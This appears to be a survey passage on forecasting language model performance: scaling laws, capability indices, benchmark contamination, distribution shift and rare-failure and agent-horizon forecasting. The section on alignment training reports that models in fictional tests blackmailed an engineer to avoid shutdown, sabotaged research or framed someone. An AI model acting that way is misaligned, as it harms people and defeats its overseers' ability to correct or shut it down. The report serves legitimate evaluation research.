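Benchmark scores are public for most models, including commercial ones, and models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this correlation to make predictions without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that account for the most variation. The first sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three accounted for about 97%.

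To predict the score on a new task, they fit

logit of score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + offset

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's values on the three sums. Fits to weaker models predicted how stronger ones would do on tasks where accuracy rises suddenly from near chance, such as unscrambling words. Predictions from training computation were much worse, because some families get more out of the same computation than others. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, where they again found accurate predictions. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from the results of weaker models. But only two strong models were available to check the predictions on one of these tests, and only one on the other.

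The research group Epoch AI sums up a model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it combines scores on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach and also uses it to forecast future capabilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula, which amounts to

logit of expected score = α × (C − D)

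where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an index of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and one with an index of 150 should score 72% and 59%. If a model's index alone determined its score on every benchmark, any two benchmarks would show accuracy on the line, with logits in place of probits, for the same reason as in Recht and colleagues' skill-and-difficulty model.

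Benchmark scores only partly fit this picture. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding. It warns that including models with a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, because a 2025 model outperforms a 2019 model on almost every benchmark. Among current models, the correlation may be much lower. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial measurement noise in leaderboard scores, based on more than 4,000 models.

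Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component accounts for only about half of the variation, though it uses different benchmarks and models than Ruan and colleagues did. A second, barely significant component separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths.

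The post considers two explanations for the shared factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work separately on every skill their customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the second explanation is right, a model could improve on every public benchmark and get no better at a job its developers never worked on. The Claude component is weak evidence for the second explanation.

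### Fits tested on later models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves stay valid as the field changes. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute that 98% of models should fall below, which they call a capability boundary. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each of the first three and tested it on the following period.

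On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary moved most on difficult maths, where more than the intended 2% of later models scored above the old one, and to a lesser extent on instruction following. The old boundaries also mostly held for a further 2,400 models released up to March 2026, with maths again the main exception.

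This test is less demanding than it sounds. The share below the curve can never be more than 2 points too high, and a flat line that ignored computation did only moderately worse, with an average error of 3.6 points on later models compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Zhang and colleagues call the relation between computation and attainable accuracy on the four stable benchmarks "nearly deterministic", which goes beyond this evidence. A boundary also gives no estimate of a particular model's score, which could be just below it or far below.

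Boundaries based on model size moved much more. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on difficult maths rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the increase may come from longer training, since this analysis holds size constant but not computation. The early curve would still have been a very poor guide to the limits of small models a few years later.

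### Choosing a commercial model

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually does not know what data the model was trained on or what the model's loss on that data is. It therefore cannot tell which loss-to-loss curve applies or where the model lies on it. If the service returns token probabilities, the hospital can measure the loss on its own records directly, but it still has to estimate accuracy from that loss.

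The index is easier to use. Suppose the hospital wants a model to assign billing codes to patient records. A model with an index of 140 gets 60% of test records right, and one with an index of 150 gets 75%. Putting these results into the formula gives a slope of 0.069 and a forecast of 81% for a new model with an index of 155. If each old model was tested on a separate set of 200 records, chance alone gives this forecast a standard error of about 4 points. Testing the new model itself on 200 records would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points, so the forecast is mainly useful before the hospital can try the model.

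Two models are also too few to check whether the curve fits. Ruan and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 models for such analyses, chosen to cover a wide range of ability. Even with that many, the index may be misleading for the model the hospital is considering. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's index by optimising for particular benchmarks.

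## Language models facing new questions, users and situations

A hospital can check a language model's benchmark scores before buying access, but its own use will differ from the benchmarks. The questions will be new, staff will phrase them differently, and pages of unrelated notes may come before each one. The model may also have to act in situations its developer never trained it for. Researchers have mostly studied these changes one at a time, and their results show how much of the drop in performance was predictable from earlier scores.

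### New arithmetic problems

GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021, so language models may have trained on its test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by writing a new test set to match the old one, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

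To build GSM1k, annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped the problem if the two answers differed. They then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

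People could hardly tell the two sets apart. They correctly picked the one new problem out of five 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy, while the strongest models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, scored about the same on both sets. Unlike on ImageNet-V2, two models with the same old score could lose very different amounts of accuracy, so the old score was not enough to predict the new one.

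Models that gave the GSM8k test problems a higher probability, as if they had seen them before, tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems. The rank correlation had an r² of 0.36, so this probability accounts for about a third of the variation in how the models rank by accuracy loss. Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities could have calculated it before writing the new problems, and it would also have helped a little in predicting the loss.

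The strongest models may have trained on GSM8k too. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore suspect that a model good enough at arithmetic can solve new problems whether or not it has trained on the old ones. Even an overfit model could solve many new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of them.

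### Test questions in the training data

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k, and developers had moved on to harder benchmarks. Test questions have kept turning up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect such questions in base models, which have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test set and their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model reproduced a programming problem, including its misspelling "examble".

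A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and the reference answer. The table gives results for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and for GSM8k. The last two columns are averages over 20 benchmarks, first with ordinary scoring and then with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8k leaked | Average score | Average, leaked questions marked wrong |
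|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the adjusted score does not predict how a model would do on new questions, because it marks a memorised question as wrong even if the model could have solved it, and it misses questions that a model memorised but did not recite. ERNIE's GSM8k score falls from 91% to 17% under this rule, but the example of Phi-2 suggests that ERNIE's real ability at arithmetic is well above 17%.

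The same paper tested models after post-training. On 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have caused part of these drops by making the tasks harder. When Kimi was asked to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test.

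Developers usually search their training data for copies of test questions and delete them, but these searches look for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

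Researchers measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and then testing it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Type of duplicate | Gain on the duplicated half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact or semantic | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
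| MBPP | Exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 2 | 7 |

Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, but for MuSR this is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related benchmark and had little chance to improve. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates hardly changed the MuSR score, so practice with the general topic does not explain the gain. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points.

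Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, where they pretrained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set for MATH, a collection of competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly perfect, but they fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, whereas Olmo 3 had 7 billion and learned from worked solutions. A model may need some reasoning ability already to learn a method from duplicates rather than just memorise the text.

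When the training data included a single copy of the test set, most models' loss on that test set fell below the estimated limit for clean training data, so loss-to-loss curves fitted to clean models would fail here too.

Contamination makes it unclear what "in distribution" means for a language model. A GSM8k score may be training accuracy for a model that memorised the questions, ID accuracy for one that trained on thousands of similar problems, and OOD accuracy for one that saw nothing like them. A single line fitted to all three models may predict none of them well. Keeping some of a benchmark's questions secret would not solve the problem, because on MuSR the scores on duplicated and unduplicated questions rose together. A related benchmark would be more informative, provided the training data does not contain duplicates of its questions.

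### From one shifted test set to another

Even with clean questions, developers must choose which shifted data to test on. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that does unusually well on one shifted test set also does so on others. They fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples from one dataset. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested each model on that dataset and on seven others.

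The plain correlation between two shifted test sets would be misleading, because accuracy on both tends to rise as ID accuracy rises. A partial correlation removes this common cause:

1. Record ID accuracy and accuracy on each shifted test set at every checkpoint.
2. For each shifted test set, fit a curve that gives the expected accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the expected accuracy from the actual accuracy. The difference is called a residual.
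4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for two test sets.

The table gives an invented example with two shifted test sets, A and B, and straight lines for the expected accuracies.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | A, actual | A, expected | B, actual | B, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 55% | 48% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | 65% | 68% | 66% |
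| 4 | 90% | 72% | 70% | 72% | 74% |

The actual accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.85. But whenever the model does 2 points better than expected on A, it does 2 points worse on B, so the partial correlation is −1. The residuals are a form of effective robustness, measured against a curve for one model's checkpoints instead of a line for many models.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations. The same two test sets could have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The ordinary scores also varied. After fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 77% on one shifted test set, SciTail, but 50% on another, PAWS, which is no better than guessing. The largest OLMo2 model scored 61% on SciTail and 70% on PAWS.

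Some of the inconsistency may be noise. The OPT models stayed close to 50% on several test sets, and if a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly chance. The study also covers only one task and very small fine-tuning sets. It tests models of up to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave more consistently.

Wenzel and colleagues had found that accuracy on one shifted image dataset predicted accuracy on another better than ID accuracy did. They compared thousands of networks, some much better than others. Boglioni and colleagues instead followed single models through fine-tuning and found that, after removing the effect of ID accuracy, one shifted score did not reliably predict another. A second test set can therefore help a developer choose between two very different models without reliably helping them choose between checkpoints of one model.

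### New groups of users

People change how they write to a language model over time, and new users bring different requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts by date, by type of user (how early people started and how often they wrote) and by place, such as California or Tokyo.

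Fine-tuning three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts and their original answers produced 81 models, which were tested in 192 combinations of old and new prompts. In each test, a model trained on the old prompts was compared with one trained on prompts from the same source as the test. Both answered 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or called a tie.

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the model trained on the old prompts lost, not a fall in accuracy. The table gives the results by type of shift. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two collections of text are distributed in a model's internal features. Randomly chosen sets of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

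| Shift | Similarity of old and new prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

A loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. A model whose answers were always slightly less complete could lose nearly every comparison and still be usable. The difference over time was small even by this measure. Excluding ties, the model trained on older prompts lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected for two equally good models.

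The design also makes the shift over time look milder than the other shifts. For a test on the sixth period, the competing model trained on prompts from all six periods, so only about a sixth of its data came from the new one, whereas for users and places it trained only on the group being tested. Some frequent users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the competing model for those users may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

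A developer could calculate the similarity score in advance, without judging any answers. In the time tests, similarity fell and losses rose as the gap between training and testing grew. That pattern did not hold for the other shifts. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate was twice as high. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, where the similarity was 0.54. The average similarity across time was also 0.54, but the loss rate was 44%.

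The study compared the models only on the new prompts, so its results can't show whether a model's score with its old users would have predicted these losses. The study is most relevant to small models that a company fine-tunes for one group of customers. It did not test how well general-purpose commercial models, which train on much more varied prompts, perform with new users.

### Unrelated text before the question

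A model that works as an agent often has to answer a question after reading long, irrelevant files or web pages. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) imitated this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, then calculated the change in accuracy for each question.

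They report two measures besides the change in average accuracy. Instability is the average size of the change in accuracy per question, whether up or down. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on 10 of 100 questions, rises from 40% to 80% on another 10 and stays the same on the rest, average accuracy does not change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

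With only twenty answers per question, chance alone would produce some apparent change. The researchers estimated how much by repeatedly sampling from the answers without extra text and comparing the samples, then subtracted this estimate from the measured change. The table gives the corrected figures for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in average accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in the worst tenth (points) |
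|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The meaningless text raised Gemini's average accuracy by 8.5 points and, on a test of short factual questions, lowered DeepSeek's by 5.9. For most models, though, the average hardly changed, even when accuracy on some questions changed a great deal. A hospital that compared only the averages for GPT-5.4 would wrongly conclude that unrelated notes harm no patients.

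It was also hard to predict which questions would change. Changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so testing one model doesn't help predict which questions will change for another. Whether a question was ambiguous made no difference. The best predictor was the model's uncertainty, meaning how much its answers to the same question varied between right and wrong across runs. Questions with more uncertainty tended to change more, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when the researchers measured uncertainty and change on separate runs. Uncertainty had almost no relation to whether the change was for better or worse.

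Most of these tests used models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, and longer irrelevant text tended to increase it. Real web pages and earlier questions from the same conversation also changed individual answers, so the effect is not limited to made-up words.

### Small changes to an instruction

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied IFEval, a benchmark on which the best models scored close to the maximum. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of them.

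For each prompt, the researchers made nine variants with help from a language model. Three reworded the prompt, three added another harmless instruction, and three changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed a group only if it followed the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of groups, the most of the 46 models in the study. The smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, the 61.8% relative drop reported in the abstract.

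Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, so the score would have fallen even if the changes had done no harm. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of groups. It did better than that because its failures tended to fall in the same groups. If it had either passed or failed all ten prompts in every group, it would have passed 95.9% of groups. The benchmark score alone is therefore consistent with passing anywhere from 66% to 95.9% of groups, even if all ten versions are assumed to be equally hard.

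The order of the models changed too. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on the groups. But the models in 7th and 17th place on the original prompts were only 3.3 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance, so a small part of the new order may be luck.

Dong and colleagues also tried to predict, before a model answered, which prompts it would fail on. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

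| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How familiar the prompt is (its probability under the model) | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The classifier needed 400 prompts with known outcomes for training, and using it requires access to the model's internals. Given one prompt that the model follows and one that it fails, the classifier would still wrongly rank the failed prompt higher about a quarter of the time. A customer of a commercial model can usually use only the first of these methods, which was barely better than guessing.

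### Alignment training in new situations

Developers also train language models to behave well, such as by being honest and not harming people, and want this behaviour to carry over to situations they did not anticipate. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train such behaviour out of its Claude models.

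The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI did nothing wrong. The table gives the rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
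| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, so they look much less like the test. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data of the other kind. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

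The effects of the two kinds of training differed more outside the test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment of this kind. Anthropic's released models fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

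This difference could not have been predicted from the test score, because both kinds of training lowered the score to about 1%. Training on near-copies of the test improved the score without a matching improvement elsewhere, much as semantic duplicates do on a benchmark. The audits were informative because none of the training data resembled them.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The table supports this for the test itself, where adding explanations to similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. The result on the broader assessment is harder to interpret because the advice data differed from the dilemmas in format as well as in how they taught ethics. The experiments used mostly mid-sized and small Claude models, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations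 their tests do not cover.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. OpenAI trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, and it behaved worse in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not extend to more realistic tests with chats and agents. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference explains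 the results.

Anthropic's later experience was also mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising the company's experience and gave no failure rate that could be used in a forecast. Lindsey wants researchers to study models' internal workings partly so that developers can predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, which they cannot yet do reliably from test scores.

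## Rare failures over many queries and long tasks

Researchers have fitted simple curves that relate a language model's failures to the number of queries it answers and to the length of its tasks, much as a fatigue curve relates a metal part's failure to its amount of use.

A model can pass a small test and still fail often in a large deployment. A model that fails on 0.3% of queries has a 5% chance of answering 1,000 test queries without a failure, but given a million queries a day, it would fail on about 3,000 of them. At that volume, even a failure rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one failure a day.

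Tests that record only one answer per query miss failures that appear over repeated tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single try, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

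### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score in a test of 1,000 queries and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
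4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives a forecast of the highest probability among the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls almost linearly once the threshold is high enough. Jones and colleagues' only argument for expecting this type is an informal analogy with the scaling laws for training loss.

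Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (test) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, so this is a power law like Basquin's.

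Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test of the highest p, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% were within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

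Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts in the broader test were too low. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. It describes typical queries well but not the few that matter most.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure anywhere in a deployment, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

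This can be high even if every p is low. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. In the tests of highest p, deployments had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, so the results do not show how well the line holds for billions of queries.

### Risky queries that the test lacks

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It extrapolates only to more queries from that distribution, and Jones and colleagues leave distribution shift to later work.

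In the example, suppose queries at every high level of risk become ten times as common after release. A deployment of 100,000 queries then contains as many risky ones as a million did before, so the highest p is 25.5% instead of 12.9%. A forecaster who knew the factor of ten could correct for it by moving the line. But if users start sending a new kind of query, the slope may change too, and the old scores contain no information about the new slope.

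Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case harm on unseen queries from their estimates for individual test queries. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), shifts, whether deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

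Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can also fail without any shift. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model likely to fail. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the common kinds of prompt, so the forecast may be far too low.

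The researchers tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the researchers had split the prompts into test and deployment sets at random.

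When the tail is straight, chance tends to make the forecast too high. The method's ranks understate, on average, how rare the top test scores are, which makes the fitted line too steep. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only a third of cases.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores in a large set of prompts lie closer to the line fitted to a small set. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error of a small model by a median factor of 3.3. The fine-tuning needs a large and varied set of prompts, so it may not help with kinds of prompts missing from that set.

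### A half-life for AI agents

On a long task, a single mistake by an agent can ruin the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not how long the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human task time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

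success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of 100 minutes completes 93% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 200-minute tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks shorter than about 1.4 minutes, one seventieth of the half-life.

A constant failure rate would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord found that his constant-rate curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. But he compared the fits by eye and called the result "merely suggestive".

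If the rate is constant, as proposed, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate implies.

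One objection is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so they can still complete a task after an early error. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. People may recover from mistakes even better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord noted that combining people of different ability in one curve could also produce this result.

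### A falling rate, or tasks of unequal difficulty?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k on three curves that all have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes.

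| | Constant rate (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 10 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at 200 minutes | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 1,000 minutes | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Length with 99% success | 87 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

The last figure is absurd as a description of people, and shows the danger of extrapolating from the middle of a curve to its end. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

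Even a k below 1 doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have one of 500 minutes. Overall success is 45% at 100 minutes and 38% at 200, so 84% of the runs that survive the first 100 minutes also survive the next 100. This is higher than the 45% for the first 100 minutes because almost all runs on the hard tasks have already failed, even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

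METR's tasks do differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed another third. A 50% success rate for such tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the agent's chances on any one of them.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length, however precise, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide more information, because if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. The amount of agreement therefore helps separate differences in difficulty from a change in the failure rate within a task.

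Zhao applied this to METR's individual runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older dataset and for three of the five with suitable data in the newer one. But this result disappeared for every strong model in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

### The same steps in a longer task

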